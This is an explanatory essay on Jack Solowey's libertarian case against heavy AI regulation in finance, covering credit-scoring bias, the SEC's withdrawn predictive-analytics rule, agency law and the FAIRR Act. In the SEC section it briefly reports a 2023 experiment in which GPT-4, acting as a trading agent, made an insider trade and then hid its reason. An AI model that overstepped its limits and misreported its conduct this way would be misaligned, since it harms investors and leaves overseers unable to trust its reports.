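# Jack Solowey's libertarian case against heavy AI regulation

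## Who Jack Solowey is and how he judges a proposed AI rule

Jack Solowey is an American lawyer who wrote about financial technology for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In 2023 and 2024 he argued that artificial intelligence (AI) brings few new risks to finance, that existing law already covers most of the old ones, and that special rules for AI can easily do more harm than good.

Solowey studied history at the University of Pennsylvania and law at New York University, then practised in the privacy and cybersecurity group of the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. He had been a research intern at the Cato Institute in 2012, and he returned as a policy analyst in its Center for Monetary and Financial Alternatives, where he covered cryptocurrency and AI, according to his staff profile, *Jack Solowey*. He held that post in September 2023. Cato has since changed his title to "Former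 Policy Analyst" on *Jack Solowey testifies at the hearing*, its page for a recording of his testimony to Congress, and does not list him among the staff on its page *Center for Monetary and Financial Alternatives*.

Cato opened the centre in 2014 to develop policies for what it called a more free-market monetary system (Cato Institute, 2014). John Allison, a former bank chief executive who ran Cato at the time, promised that the centre's scholars would challenge the Federal Reserve and the financial regulators as nobody had in a century. He blamed the 2008 financial crisis on bad regulation, not on too little of it. Solowey shares some of that suspicion of regulation in his work on AI, but the test he proposes does not depend on it, so an official who believes in strong regulation could also apply the test.

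Solowey's case and the replies to it use several terms from law and economics. Precautionary regulation restricts a technology before anyone has shown harm, or requires its makers to show first that it is safe. The usual alternative is liability, under which a court makes someone pay for harm after it happens. Much American liability comes from common law, which judges develop case by case, rather than from statutes or the rules of government agencies. Agency law is the part of common law that determines when one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) and who answers for the harm. It does not concern government agencies. Solowey later took it as a model for AI. The least cost avoider is economists' term for the party who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost and who, on one view, should therefore be liable for it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI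 models of its time. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter.

### Five concerns among the regulators

Solowey set out his test in Law360, a news service for lawyers, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, while Washington was responding to it. *Regulators Must Avert Overreach When Targeting AI* (Solowey, 2023) grouped that year's statements, guidance and proposed rules from eight federal financial agencies under five concerns.

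Officials' most straightforward concern was competence. They wanted AI tools to be fit for purpose and worried about unreliable estimates and chatbots that give customers wrong or useless answers. On data protection, they feared hackers and the misuse of personal information, whether it came from training data or from what customers typed into an application.

Bias drew perhaps the most attention. Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), and three other officials warned that AI could "automate unlawful discrimination". American law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately excludes a protected group without a sufficient business reason, regardless of intent.

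Regulators also asked whether firms that use AI could still honour their duties to customers. Investment advisers, whom clients pay for advice about securities, owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in another person's interest. Broker-dealers, which buy and sell securities for customers or for themselves, have their own conduct rules. The fear was that firms would train models to put the firm's profit ahead of the client. The same fear was behind a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed in 2023.

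The remaining concern was transparency. Not even the developers of a black-box AI model can fully explain why it produces a given output. Regulators saw this opacity as a risk in itself and as an obstacle to handling other risks, because bias and conflicts of interest are hard to root out when nobody can see the basis of a decision.

### Three steps before a new rule

Solowey thinks that regulators go wrong mainly by mistaking old risks for new ones. He would have them first ask whether applying AI to a financial activity meaningfully changes the character of that activity, a question he credits to his Cato colleague Jennifer Schulp. A common answer is that AI changes the scale. Solowey replies that a firm does not make any single conversation riskier by reaching more customers more often. He puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule, so anyone who insists that quantity matters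 still has to explain why existing rules are inadequate.

In a footnote, he makes an exception. New technology can call for new guidance, but chiefly where it reduces risk and so makes old rules a poor fit, not where it merely expands a familiar business. An official who follows this will find it easier to loosen rules than to tighten them. That preference may be wise, but it doesn't follow from asking whether a technology changes the risk.

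Solowey also objects to holding AI to a stricter standard than people. The law does not punish human advisers for every wrong forecast or call centres for every unhelpful answer, so he thinks officials should presume against a zero-tolerance standard for a machine that makes the same mistakes. The comparison is fair in that a customer without a chatbot would get the call centre rather than a perfect adviser. It is weaker when mistakes repeat. Different loan officers make different errors, so an applicant misjudged by one can try another, whereas a single model makes the same error about every similar applicant. Solowey could accept a stricter standard for repeated errors without giving up his rule, because it is only a presumption.

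Once a regulator has found a real risk, Solowey wants the remedy aimed narrowly at the harm. He gives the example of halicin (his text has "helicin"), a new antibiotic for infections that resist existing drugs, which scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) discovered in 2020 using a black-box model. The scientists could test whether the molecule worked without knowing how the model had picked it. A severe restriction on unexplained models would have prevented the discovery. Solowey thinks market predictions can be just as testable, and he concludes that rules should address outcomes and leave alone the inner workings of models that nobody can yet fully explain.

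The halicin example supports less than he wants it to. Drug regulation is about as precautionary as regulation gets, since a company may not sell a new antibiotic until trials have shown that it is safe and effective. Halicin shows that a good test can stand in for an explanation, but not that a firm may skip the test or run it on the public. Some outputs are also hard to test. A trader soon learns whether a forecast was right, but a lender who refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid.

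Finally, Solowey would count the benefits that a rule would forgo and give them equal consideration with the risks. The CFPB had worried that chatbots would shut out customers with limited English. He answers that advanced models can translate into more languages than a typical call centre offers, and can fit an explanation to the customer's education. He also quotes Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, on machine learning as a cheap way to extend credit to people who cannot otherwise get it. Solowey concedes that none of these gains is guaranteed. He also puts no figures on them, so an official trying to weigh benefits and risks equally would still have to rely heavily on guesswork.

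### A lender's credit-scoring model

Credit scoring is a hard case for the test, and Solowey mentions it without working through it. Suppose a lender replaces a scorecard that has a dozen variables with a machine-learning model that has several hundred. The new model predicts default better, but nobody at the lender can say exactly why it turned down a particular applicant.

An essayist for the Federalist Society, an organisation of conservative and libertarian lawyers, argues that the choice of model does not change the risk, and Solowey would probably agree. A credit score estimates the chance that a borrower will default, whatever the mathematics behind it. The lender must still keep protected characteristics and close stand-ins for them out of the inputs, and must still tell refused applicants why they were refused. Credit scoring is already opaque to customers, because ordinary scorecards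 rely on techniques such as reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved, and hardly any borrower could follow an explanation of them.

The law in question, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and entitles anyone they refuse to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Act, does not require lenders to give a fixed number of reasons, describe how a factor counted against the applicant, or use any one method for picking the reasons. But the reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on refusals based on complex algorithms. The law firm Krieg DeVault summarised the Bureau's position as being that a lender cannot excuse a breach on the grounds that its technology is "too complicated or opaque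 to understand".

Here Solowey's advice to rely on existing law conflicts with his advice to judge outcomes. However accurate a model is, a lender cannot lawfully use it to refuse applicants unless the lender can identify its main reasons for each refusal. This decades-old restriction on black boxes governs how lenders decide, not the result. The Federalist Society essayist goes further, arguing that lenders should make each variable affect the rating in only one direction so that applicants can learn how to improve it, even where a curve with a peak in the middle would fit the data better. Under a comparable duty to explain, the MIT scientists could not have acted on their model's suggestion until somebody had explained it.

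Solowey could reply that the duty binds a human loan officer just as it binds a model, so it does not single out AI, and that software can often approximate a complicated model closely enough to name the factors that mattered most. How closely it can do so is disputed. *Unpacking the Black Box*, by the economists Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024), points to earlier research in which simple explanations failed to capture relevant behaviour of the underlying model. Even an accurate reason may be of little use to the person who receives it. The Federalist Society essayist gives the example of an American Express customer whose credit limit fell because other people who used their cards at the same shops had repaid badly.

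Giving reasons helps even less against bias, which may show only across thousands of decisions. Every refusal letter can cite a true and sensible reason, such as a short credit history, while the model rejects one group far more often than another. Blattner and colleagues studied this with credit-bureau data, using more than 500 variables and a training set of over 200,000 borrowers. Without any oversight, the lender in their exercise was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants. With ten thousand applicants in each group, the minority group would receive 450 fewer approvals, and no single letter would reveal the gap. The gap does not prove unlawful discrimination, since the groups may differ in risk, but an official has to see the whole pattern to raise the question. Solowey is right that scale need not add risk to any given customer interaction, but his remark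 does not account for this kind of harm.

The same exercise also gives good evidence for his advice to aim narrowly. Blattner and colleagues assumed a regulator who can see only a simplified description of the lender's model, and compared what different policies would achieve:

- Allowing only a very simple, fully transparent model cut the approval gap by just 1.0 percentage point and made the predictions considerably worse.
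- Allowing the complex model, subject to checks on a summary of its average behaviour, brought the gap down to 0.9 points.
- Allowing the complex model, subject to checks on the variables most closely related to group differences, brought the gap close to zero, and the score still predicted risk well.

A ban on black boxes produced the worst outcome for both lender and regulator. The economists add that a simple model can still be the better choice when the lender's and regulator's aims differ widely, or when complexity adds little accuracy. Their result supports well-targeted supervision rather than leaving lenders alone, since the gap closed because a regulator looked for it. A model makes that search easier in one respect, because an official can examine its decisions more systematically than those of many loan officers.

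The Federalist Society essayist supplies some figures on the potential benefits, which Solowey leaves out. The consultancy Oliver Wyman estimated that 49 million American adults have no conventional credit score. In an MIT study, forecasts that combined customers' transactions with credit-bureau data cut total losses by 6 to 25 per cent. People without a score have the most to gain if a better model finds reliable borrowers among them. But Blattner and colleagues cite work suggesting that algorithmic underwriting can lower approval rates for disadvantaged groups. A regulator therefore has to check who gets the loans rather than assume that a more accurate model will widen access.

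### Federal guidance in 2026

Federal policy on these questions has changed a good deal since Solowey wrote. On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* list includes the 2022 circular on complex algorithms and a 2023 circular on the sample forms that lenders use to explain refusals. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the Bureau did not question the content of the documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. Lenders must still give applicants a statement of reasons because the Act itself requires it, but they no longer have the Bureau's explanation of how that duty applies to a model that nobody understands. The 2022 circular had been close to Solowey's starting point, that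 old law covers the new technology.

A larger change followed in April 2026, when the Bureau issued a final rule stating that the Act does not authorise claims of disparate impact. In the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Bureau relied mainly on the statute's wording. When it proposed the rule, it had also worried that lenders unsure of the effect on protected groups might avoid innovative or cheaper methods, which is essentially Solowey's point about lost benefits. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, and most opposed the change. Many opponents argued that disparate impact matters particularly for AI-driven credit models, where intent is hard to prove. Some supporters answered that the ban on disparate treatment still covers lenders who deliberately use a proxy for race or sex.

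The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but the Bureau had already changed its practice. It told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and instead looked for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). If a model produces a skewed pattern that nobody intended, there will be no such evidence.

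Plaintiffs can still claim disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending, and under some state laws, and the courts will ultimately decide what the 1974 Act means. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer's (2026) announcement for the National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent them. Law360 counted it as the second such suit in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

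For credit cards and car loans, the answer to Solowey's opening question has changed since 2023. Regulation B recognised disparate impact then, so an official who wanted a new rule against biased scoring models would have struggled to say why existing law was inadequate. The Bureau now reads the Act as not covering disparities that nobody intended, so the official could point to that gap. Solowey could still object that a change in the law opened the gap, not AI, and that any rule to close it should apply to every method of scoring credit, including old scorecards.

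## The SEC's rule on predictive data analytics and the case for disclosure

Solowey advises regulators to rely on existing law unless AI changes the risk. In securities regulation, he defended that advice against the SEC, which believed existing law left a gap. On July 26, 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on the software that broker-dealers and investment advisers use when they deal with the public, and gave its reasons in *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023). The commissioners voted 3–2 for the proposal, with the Democrats in favour, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry*. In October, Solowey and Jennifer Schulp, then director of financial regulation studies at his Cato centre, sent the SEC a 21-page letter from the Cato Institute (2023) asking it to withdraw the proposal.

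To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a broker's app ranks two funds that hold the same shares. On a $10,000 investment, Fund A costs the customer $5 a year and pays the broker nothing. Fund B costs $20 a year, and its manager pays $10 of that to the broker. The app scores each fund by subtracting one point for every dollar the customer pays and adding two points for every dollar the broker receives. Fund A scores −5 and Fund B scores 0, so the app ranks the more expensive fund first.

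### Existing law on conflicts of interest

The main rule for brokers is Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019. It applies when a broker-dealer recommends a security or an investment strategy to someone who invests for personal or household purposes. Its text is in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), under *Regulation best interest*.

If the app's ranking is a recommendation, the broker must tell the customer in writing about the material fees and the payment from Fund B. Even after disclosing these, the broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in that customer's best interest and does not put the broker's interest first. Fund B holds the same shares as the other fund and costs four times as much, so the broker would struggle to justify ranking it first, however prominent the notice about the payment.

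In the Cato Institute letter, Schulp and Solowey describe the regulation as "not requiring the elimination of conflicts". This is generally right, because a firm may usually disclose a conflict instead of removing it, but they overlook an exception. Firms must eliminate sales contests, quotas, bonuses and non-cash rewards for selling particular securities within a limited period, a ban that the SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on conflicts repeats. For example, a broker could not lawfully offer its staff a holiday for selling the most of a particular fund in December.

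Firms must also mitigate other incentives that tempt an individual employee to put the firm or themselves ahead of the customer. This duty covers only incentives for a "natural person", so it doesn't apply to an app. A firm that builds its own profit into a ranking formula therefore avoids a restriction it would face if it gave its human brokers the same incentive. It must still disclose or eliminate the conflict and meet the duty of care.

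None of this applies unless the ranking is a recommendation. In 2021 the trading app Robinhood told the SEC that the commission had explicitly placed its self-directed business outside Regulation Best Interest. Schulp and Solowey answer that the test for a recommendation is flexible enough to cover digital messages, and that other rules cover the rest. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, prohibits false or misleading communications, and federal law prohibits fraud. Those rules would stop the broker from calling Fund B the cheaper fund, but it is much less clear that they would prevent the broker from ranking it first.

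Investment advisers have a broader duty that lasts throughout the client relationship, but they too can generally deal with a conflict through full and fair disclosure and the client's informed consent.

### How the proposed rule would have worked

The proposal would have required a firm to take these steps:

1. Identify its "covered technology", meaning any algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". A game-like prompt to trade would count, but a page that only shows an account balance would not.
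2. Find where it uses that technology with investors. This includes an adviser who passes on the software's suggestion in a meeting, but not purely clerical work or legal compliance.
3. Test the technology for conflicts of interest before first using it, before any material change and periodically afterwards. A conflict exists whenever the technology takes the firm's interest into account, however slightly.
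4. Decide whether the conflict puts the firm's interest ahead of the investor's.
5. If it does, promptly "eliminate, or neutralize the effect of," the conflict. Disclosure alone is not enough.

Firms would also have had to write policies for all this, review them every year and keep records.

The two-fund app uses covered technology, and its formula counts the broker's income, so it has a conflict. To see whether the conflict puts the broker's interests first, the firm could run the ranking with and without the payment. Without it, Fund A scores −5 and Fund B scores −20, so Fund A ranks first. With it, Fund B scores 0 and Fund A scores −5, so Fund B ranks first. The SEC gave a very similar example, in which an algorithm displays investments that earn the firm more above others of equal or better quality. A firm with such an algorithm would have to address the conflict.

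The broker could eliminate the conflict by refusing payments from funds or by removing them from the formula, though it could not replace them with a proxy. It could also neutralise the conflict with what the SEC called a "counterweight". If the app counted the customer's costs double, Fund A would score −10 and Fund B −20, and the cheaper fund would lead again. But the same weight might not work for other funds. A fund that cost $6 and paid the broker $5 would score −2 and still beat Fund A. For a simple ranking like this one, removing the payment from the formula is safer than trying to offset it.

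These duties would have applied whether or not the ranking was a recommendation, and they would have covered black-box models. If a firm could not tell whether a conflict of interest led its model to favor the firm over investors, it would have had to assume so or stop using the model. The SEC suggested adding features that explain a model's output, or limiting who could use the model and for what.

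### Spreadsheets and ordinary profit motives

Schulp and Solowey object first to the scope of the rule, and they have a good case. In their Cato Institute letter, they cite Mark Uyeda, one of the two commissioners who voted against the proposal, who said the definition probably covered calculators. The SEC itself wrote that a spreadsheet would count if it used past correlations to recommend a mix of assets. A firm with simple tools would still have had to do a review, though it could have done a simpler one. Under Solowey's own test for new rules, this counts against the proposal, since firms have used spreadsheets for decades. The SEC asked the public whether to limit the definition to AI and predictive analytics, but Schulp and Solowey would have opposed that version too, because it would still have ruled out disclosure as a remedy.

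They also argue that the SEC defined "conflict" too broadly. Brokers want customers to trade and advisers want more money to manage, so nearly all their software serves some interest of the firm, whether or not it harms anyone. The SEC answered that a firm cannot know which of a model's thousands of inputs matter until it checks. The rule would have required firms to fix only the conflicts that put their interests ahead of their customers', so this objection is mainly about the cost of reviews and paperwork. The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund companies, estimated that cost at $30 billion over the first decade, three times the SEC's projection.

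A harder problem is deciding what an investor's interest is. The letter cites a survey in which 59 per cent of investors aged 18 to 34 gave entertainment as a reason to invest. An app that encourages frequent trading may give some of them what they want. This difficulty does not arise with two funds that hold the same shares but charge different fees, because hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same thing. The objection is therefore strong against a rule on prompts to trade but weak against a rule on rankings like the one in the example.

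Solowey's Law360 article gave no figures for the benefits that regulation might prevent, but the letter gives some. The share of investors who placed trades on a mobile app rose from 30 per cent in 2018 to 44 per cent in 2021, and 79 per cent of people who opened accounts in 2020 were still in the market two years later. These figures show that many people use apps and that most new investors stayed, but not that the apps need conflicted rankings to attract them. If the broker removed Fund B's payment from its formula, customers would still have the app, although the broker might charge for it in some other way.

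### Scale, motive and opaque models

The SEC feared that software could quickly spread a conflict of interest to a huge number of investors. Schulp and Solowey repeat his Law360 answer that a bigger audience does not raise the risk to any one customer. That is true of the app as described, since its formula doesn't change as customers are added. But a bigger audience would raise each customer's risk if the app could learn, because a broker with a million customers can try dozens of designs, see which ones sell Fund B, and show each new customer the version that worked best on similar people.

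They also accuse the SEC of a category error. Salespeople have always earned more by selling more or by selling higher-margin products, and AI changes how they reach customers, not their incentives. A human broker would find Fund B's payment just as tempting. But the SEC also described an unintended bias. An algorithm that had current fees for the firm's own funds and outdated, higher fees for identical funds from other companies would favour the firm's funds. Disclosing that the firm profits from its own funds would not warn the customer that the comparison was wrong.

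Their best argument is that a broker can disclose a conflict of interest even when its model is a black box. Even if nobody can explain why the model showed Fund B to a particular customer, the broker knows that Fund B pays it and can say so in a label beside the fund. They point out that a smoker can understand that nicotine is addictive without studying molecular biology, and that clients do not know exactly how a human adviser thinks either. They also found an inconsistency in the SEC's proposal, which said in one passage that firms with black-box models "likely may not meet" the new duty and in another that compliance was impossible.

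One of the SEC's own examples supports Schulp and Solowey's case for disclosure. In an enforcement case against Charles Schwab, the SEC alleged that an adviser had marketed automated portfolios as the product of a disciplined method, when it had preset the share held in cash because an affiliate earned guaranteed revenue from that cash. Since the case was about a failure to disclose, Schulp and Solowey reasonably ask why it should count as evidence against disclosure.

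Still, a label can disclose a conflict of interest without showing how much it affected the recommendation. A customer who sees a "Sponsored" tag on Fund B would not learn that Fund A would otherwise have come first. The broker may not know this either if it uses a black-box model.

Wayne Wang of the University of California, Berkeley, proposes stronger disclosure in *Regulating Algorithmic Accountability in Financial Advising*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Firms would explain their AI policies and publish comparisons between AI and non-AI recommendations, using common benchmarks and plain language. Wang agrees with Schulp and Solowey that AI creates no fundamentally new conflicts, but takes the danger of misconduct by the software more seriously than they do. The post cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as an autonomous trading agent, made an insider trade and then concealed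 the reason. Even this fuller disclosure would depend on good testing, because firms cannot disclose concealed misconduct that they have not detected.

### The gamification experiment

Solowey made the argument for a wider audience in an op-ed on the Cato Institute website. He took his theme from the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and described Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, as a contender for the government's "chief techno-pessimist". According to Solowey, the SEC thought that AI would leave investors "utterly incapable of thinking for themselves". The SEC actually made the more modest claim that disclosure alone would not deal with some conflicts of interest, and it acknowledged that the technology could improve returns and access to markets.

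The op-ed also suggests that anyone who has ignored an online advertisement will see that the SEC exaggerated the power of targeted marketing. But a broker can profit by persuading only a small share of its customers. If a ranking moves 5 percent of a million customers into Fund B, with $10,000 each, the broker earns $500,000 a year.

The letter offers better evidence, from a randomised online experiment on trading platforms. *Trading Gamification and Investor Behavior*, by Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican, found that "hedonic" features such as confetti and achievement badges raised trading volume by 5.17 per cent on average. It also found that people who trade a lot tend to choose game-like platforms. This self-selection accounted for 70 per cent of the difference in trading between game-like and other platforms, and the features themselves for 30 per cent.

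Schulp and Solowey report these numbers correctly and call the effect "relatively minor". They also note that people who trade more tend to prefer game-like platforms. But they leave out Chapkovski and colleagues' findings that participants with lower financial literacy preferred these platforms, and that those who preferred them traded in a noisier way. So the features may have little effect on the average person and still attract the customers least able to judge a conflict of interest.

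The experiment gives good reason to doubt that confetti explains most of the heavy trading on such apps. It is much weaker evidence about personalised persuasion by AI, because badges differ greatly from a model that uses data on each customer to adjust its pitch. The main result also concerns how much people traded, while the broker in the example wants to change which fund they buy. Another finding is closer to the SEC's worry. Notifications about price trends helped investors with accurate beliefs to learn, but reinforced the mistakes of those with mistaken beliefs. An average across both groups would hide the harm, and a firm that could tell them apart could choose whom to notify.

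A Canadian experiment, described on the investor-education site GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca, tested steering more directly. The researchers measured how much people traded "promoted" stocks after being shown social interactions or information about social norms, or being offered the chance to copy a successful user. Two of these techniques, including social interactions, significantly affected trading. The techniques were not personalised AI systems either, but the result makes it harder to assume that investors ignore such cues.

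### The case against relying on disclosure

The law professor James Tierney defended the proposal at length in *The SEC’s data analytics rule and the “Netflix problem” in securities regulation* (2023), which compares financial apps with Netflix, whose algorithm keeps people watching by learning what to show them next. Brokers can shape customers' choices in the same way without recommending anything, so much of this influence falls outside Regulation Best Interest. Tierney wanted to extend important parts of that regulation to cover it.

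Tierney also thinks that market pressure will not protect small investors, because the technology is opaque, people have behavioural limits and too little information is available in the market. Wang disagrees and expects customers to leave firms whose conflicts they discover. The two-fund app example supports Tierney's view, because a customer who buys Fund B overpays by $15 a year, will probably never notice, and so has no reason to leave.

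Micah Hauptman and Dylan Bruce of the Consumer Federation of America similarly wrote that firms could use technology to push investors towards profitable products "without making formal recommendations", InsuranceNewsNet reported.

Behavioural design creates a further problem for disclosure. A notice supplies missing information, but the SEC argued that the problem sometimes lies in "human psychological factors, rather than a lack of information". The commission quoted a 2021 letter from commenters at Pace University, who reported that many people in their survey believed features such as lists of top-moving stocks had influenced their decisions. They added that such features may also influence investors unconsciously. A customer may read that Fund B pays the broker and still pick it because it is listed first.

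Schulp and Solowey answer that the same design skills can make disclosure work better. An app can put the notice on the fund's own card, where customers see it as they choose, instead of burying it in a long document. They cite research from Yale and the South Korean university KAIST suggesting that people who receive targeted advertisements can become more likely to compare products. If a label on Fund B led most customers to check Fund A, the case for banning the ranking would be much weaker. The gamification experiment can't show whether a label would have that effect, because it tested game-like features and not warnings about them.

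A compromise could follow Regulation Best Interest, which leaves most conflicts to disclosure and bans a short list of sales incentives. A rule could forbid apps to consider payments to the broker when they rank near-identical products, but leave prompts to trade to disclosure, since investors' interests differ there. This would be far narrower than the SEC's proposal, and it would fit Solowey's advice to aim at a specific harm better than a general objection to eliminating conflicts does.

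### The withdrawal in 2025

The SEC never adopted the rule. The commission withdrew it and a batch of other proposals in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), issued on June 12, 2025, and effective June 17. It said that it did not intend to finalise any of them and would issue a new proposal if it decided to act.

Schulp and Solowey got the result they asked for, but there is no evidence that their letter caused it. The SEC gave no reason specific to this rule, and the same notice ended proposals on outsourcing by investment advisers and on how brokers execute customers' orders. In *One Fell Swoop*, the law firm Carlton Fields counted 14 withdrawn proposals and linked the withdrawals to the Trump administration's regulatory overhaul and the philosophy of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. The letter was also one of many, as InsuranceNewsNet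 counted 53 comments when the consultation closed, most of them from industry opponents of the rule.

Regulation Best Interest, including its ban on certain sales contests, remained in force in August 2026. It would cover the two-fund app only if the ranking counted as a recommendation.

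## Who should be liable when an AI system breaks the law

Solowey has written twice about who should be liable when an AI system gives careless advice or makes an illegal trade. In 2023 he proposed using agency law to decide, and in 2024 he opposed a Senate bill that, as he read it, would hold the companies that supply AI models responsible for what their users do.

### Agency law for AI advisers

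Solowey's 2023 essay for the Cato Institute begins with "robo-advisers", automated services such as Betterment and Wealthfront that spread a customer's money across investments by a fixed method. The SEC treated them as investment advisers in its 2017 guidance. This worked because an identifiable company ran each service, offered it as investment advice and registered with the SEC.

Solowey thinks large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not fit that arrangement. The user decides what a general-purpose model is for, often in the middle of a conversation. Programs such as AutoGPT, released in March 2023, split a broad goal into smaller tasks, so investment advice could be one step in following the instruction "help me get my house in order". He also expected capable open-source models to be everywhere soon, many with hardly any safety controls. He argued that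 trying to register every model that might give investment advice would become "regulatory whack-a-mole".

Solowey is probably right about registering models, but regulators have other ways to act in advance. An order to buy shares normally goes through a broker and often an exchange, whether a person or an AI system decided to place it. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, describes these intermediaries as gatekeepers. Their involvement makes trading much easier to supervise than online speech about investments, so Solowey's objection is stronger for software that only gives advice than for software that trades.

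To see how agency law would work instead, take an invented case. A retired woman tells an AI agent to keep her $50,000 of savings safe. It puts everything into one volatile share and loses $20,000. The Cato Institute essay offers her several possible claims:

- **Authority.** A principal generally answers for what an agent does within the authority the principal gave it. A court would ask whether the developer's words or conduct would lead a reasonable user to think the model was meant to give investment advice. Marketing materials would count, and so would the README file, the notes that accompany a piece of software. If the developer had called the model an experimental text generator and warned against using it for investment advice, her claim would be weak.
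- **Negligence.** Even where the model exceeded its authority, the developer could be liable for carelessness in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" it. The standard is the care of a reasonable programmer, so a developer who followed sensible industry practice would have a defence.
- **The model's own duty.** If she asked for personal advice and the model gave it, the model itself would owe her a fiduciary duty. A court would judge its performance against similar systems, and would expect less of a chatbot with old information than of an agent with access to the internet.

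The user can be a principal too. If the agent had manipulated the market on the woman's behalf, the people it harmed might have a claim against her.

The law would have to change before a model could owe anyone a duty. Under the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of the case law, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. Solowey answers that the law already treats corporations as persons, and that nineteenth-century admiralty courts let people sue ships because it was practical.

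A court can recover money by selling a ship, but Solowey concedes that recovering money from an AI application would be "fairly impossible" at present. He suggests that an application might one day keep part of the commissions it earns, which would give it funds to pay with. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that a program that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Agency law exists largely to control such conflicts.

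Solowey's other remedy is rescission, which means undoing a contract that the agent made. The retired woman would return the shares, now worth $30,000, and get her $50,000 back. But the seller, who may have done nothing wrong, would bear the $20,000 loss. Rescission also does nothing for outsiders who lose money when an agent manipulates a price. So the model's own duty adds little in practice, and an injured user has to rely on the developer's promises or prove that the developer was negligent.

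If liability depends on the developer's promises, a developer could avoid it by writing a broad disclaimer, even while knowing that people use the model for investing. Kolt warns that a principal's liability usually depends on how much control it has over the agent, so a naive use of agency law could reward companies for losing control of their systems. Solowey's negligence rule partly meets this concern, since failing to supervise a model can itself be negligent. But the rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict.

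Agency law also assumes that the user knows whom the agent serves. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a shopping agent whose developer has secretly instructed it to favour shops that share revenue with the developer. An investment agent could favour a fund in the same way. A court would then have to decide whether the developer was a second principal, and the README test does not help much there.

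### The FAIRR Act

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act on December 18, 2023. Much of it dealt with research and coordination among financial regulators. Solowey objected to the liability clause in section 7.

Many securities offences require scienter, meaning intent or a similarly guilty state of mind. The U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023) would treat anyone who "deploys or causes to be deployed" an AI model as having met that requirement for the model's actions and any outcome of its use. They would be liable as if they had done it themselves, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it, such as maintaining and enforcing suitable written policies. The bill would also stop developers from using waivers to escape certain claims over defective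 models.

Solowey replied in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, published in The Regulatory Review in April 2024. He mainly argues that liability should fall on the least cost avoider, the party that can prevent the violation at the lowest cost, and that this is rarely the company that supplies the model. A broker-dealer that uses a general-purpose model has its own compliance staff and knows its own business. He thinks even an amateur can usually get legal advice about one planned activity for less than a provider would spend guarding against every possible violation.

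He also suspects that legislators and plaintiffs like AI providers as defendants because providers can afford large payouts. Plaintiffs would tend to go after a provider that merely failed to prevent a violation rather than the user who committed it, and the provider would end up paying for other people's wrongdoing. Solowey admits that a fixed defendant would save courts time and money in finding out whom to blame. Following the law professor Richard Epstein, he asks whether worse incentives would cancel that saving. He thinks they would, and quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's prediction that full liability for every kind of output "would probably bankrupt" AI providers.

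His legal objections start with product liability, the law on harm from defective products. In most of the United States, it covers injury to people and damage to property but not purely financial loss, the usual harm from a securities violation. A provider might also argue that a user who prompted the model to break the law had modified the product or used it abnormally. Agency law makes a principal liable only for acts within the scope of the agent's employment, which courts determine case by case. Private fraud suits under the main securities statute require an "intent to deceive, manipulate, or defraud", which the bill would have presumed.

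These are reasonable objections to making providers pay for everything, but the bill did not do that. Section 7 covers whoever deploys a model and does not mention providers. Deployers plainly include the broker-dealer that Solowey considers the least cost avoider. The words "directly or indirectly" and "causes to be deployed" might also cover the developer, so his reading is possible but not the only one.

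Solowey mentions the bill's defence of reasonable steps at the start of his article, then argues mostly against liability without it. He cites Gensler, who had described the bill as strict liability, meaning liability regardless of fault. Rauterberg thinks the defence turned it into something close to a negligence standard. Solowey had recommended nearly the same standard for developers a year earlier.

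The bill still differs from ordinary negligence law in two ways that support Solowey's case. It appears to make the defendant prove that it was careful, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the injured person has to prove carelessness. It would also have treated a careless firm as though it had intended fraud. A narrower bill could have avoided most of Solowey's objection about intent by creating a separate offence of negligently deploying a model, with lower penalties.

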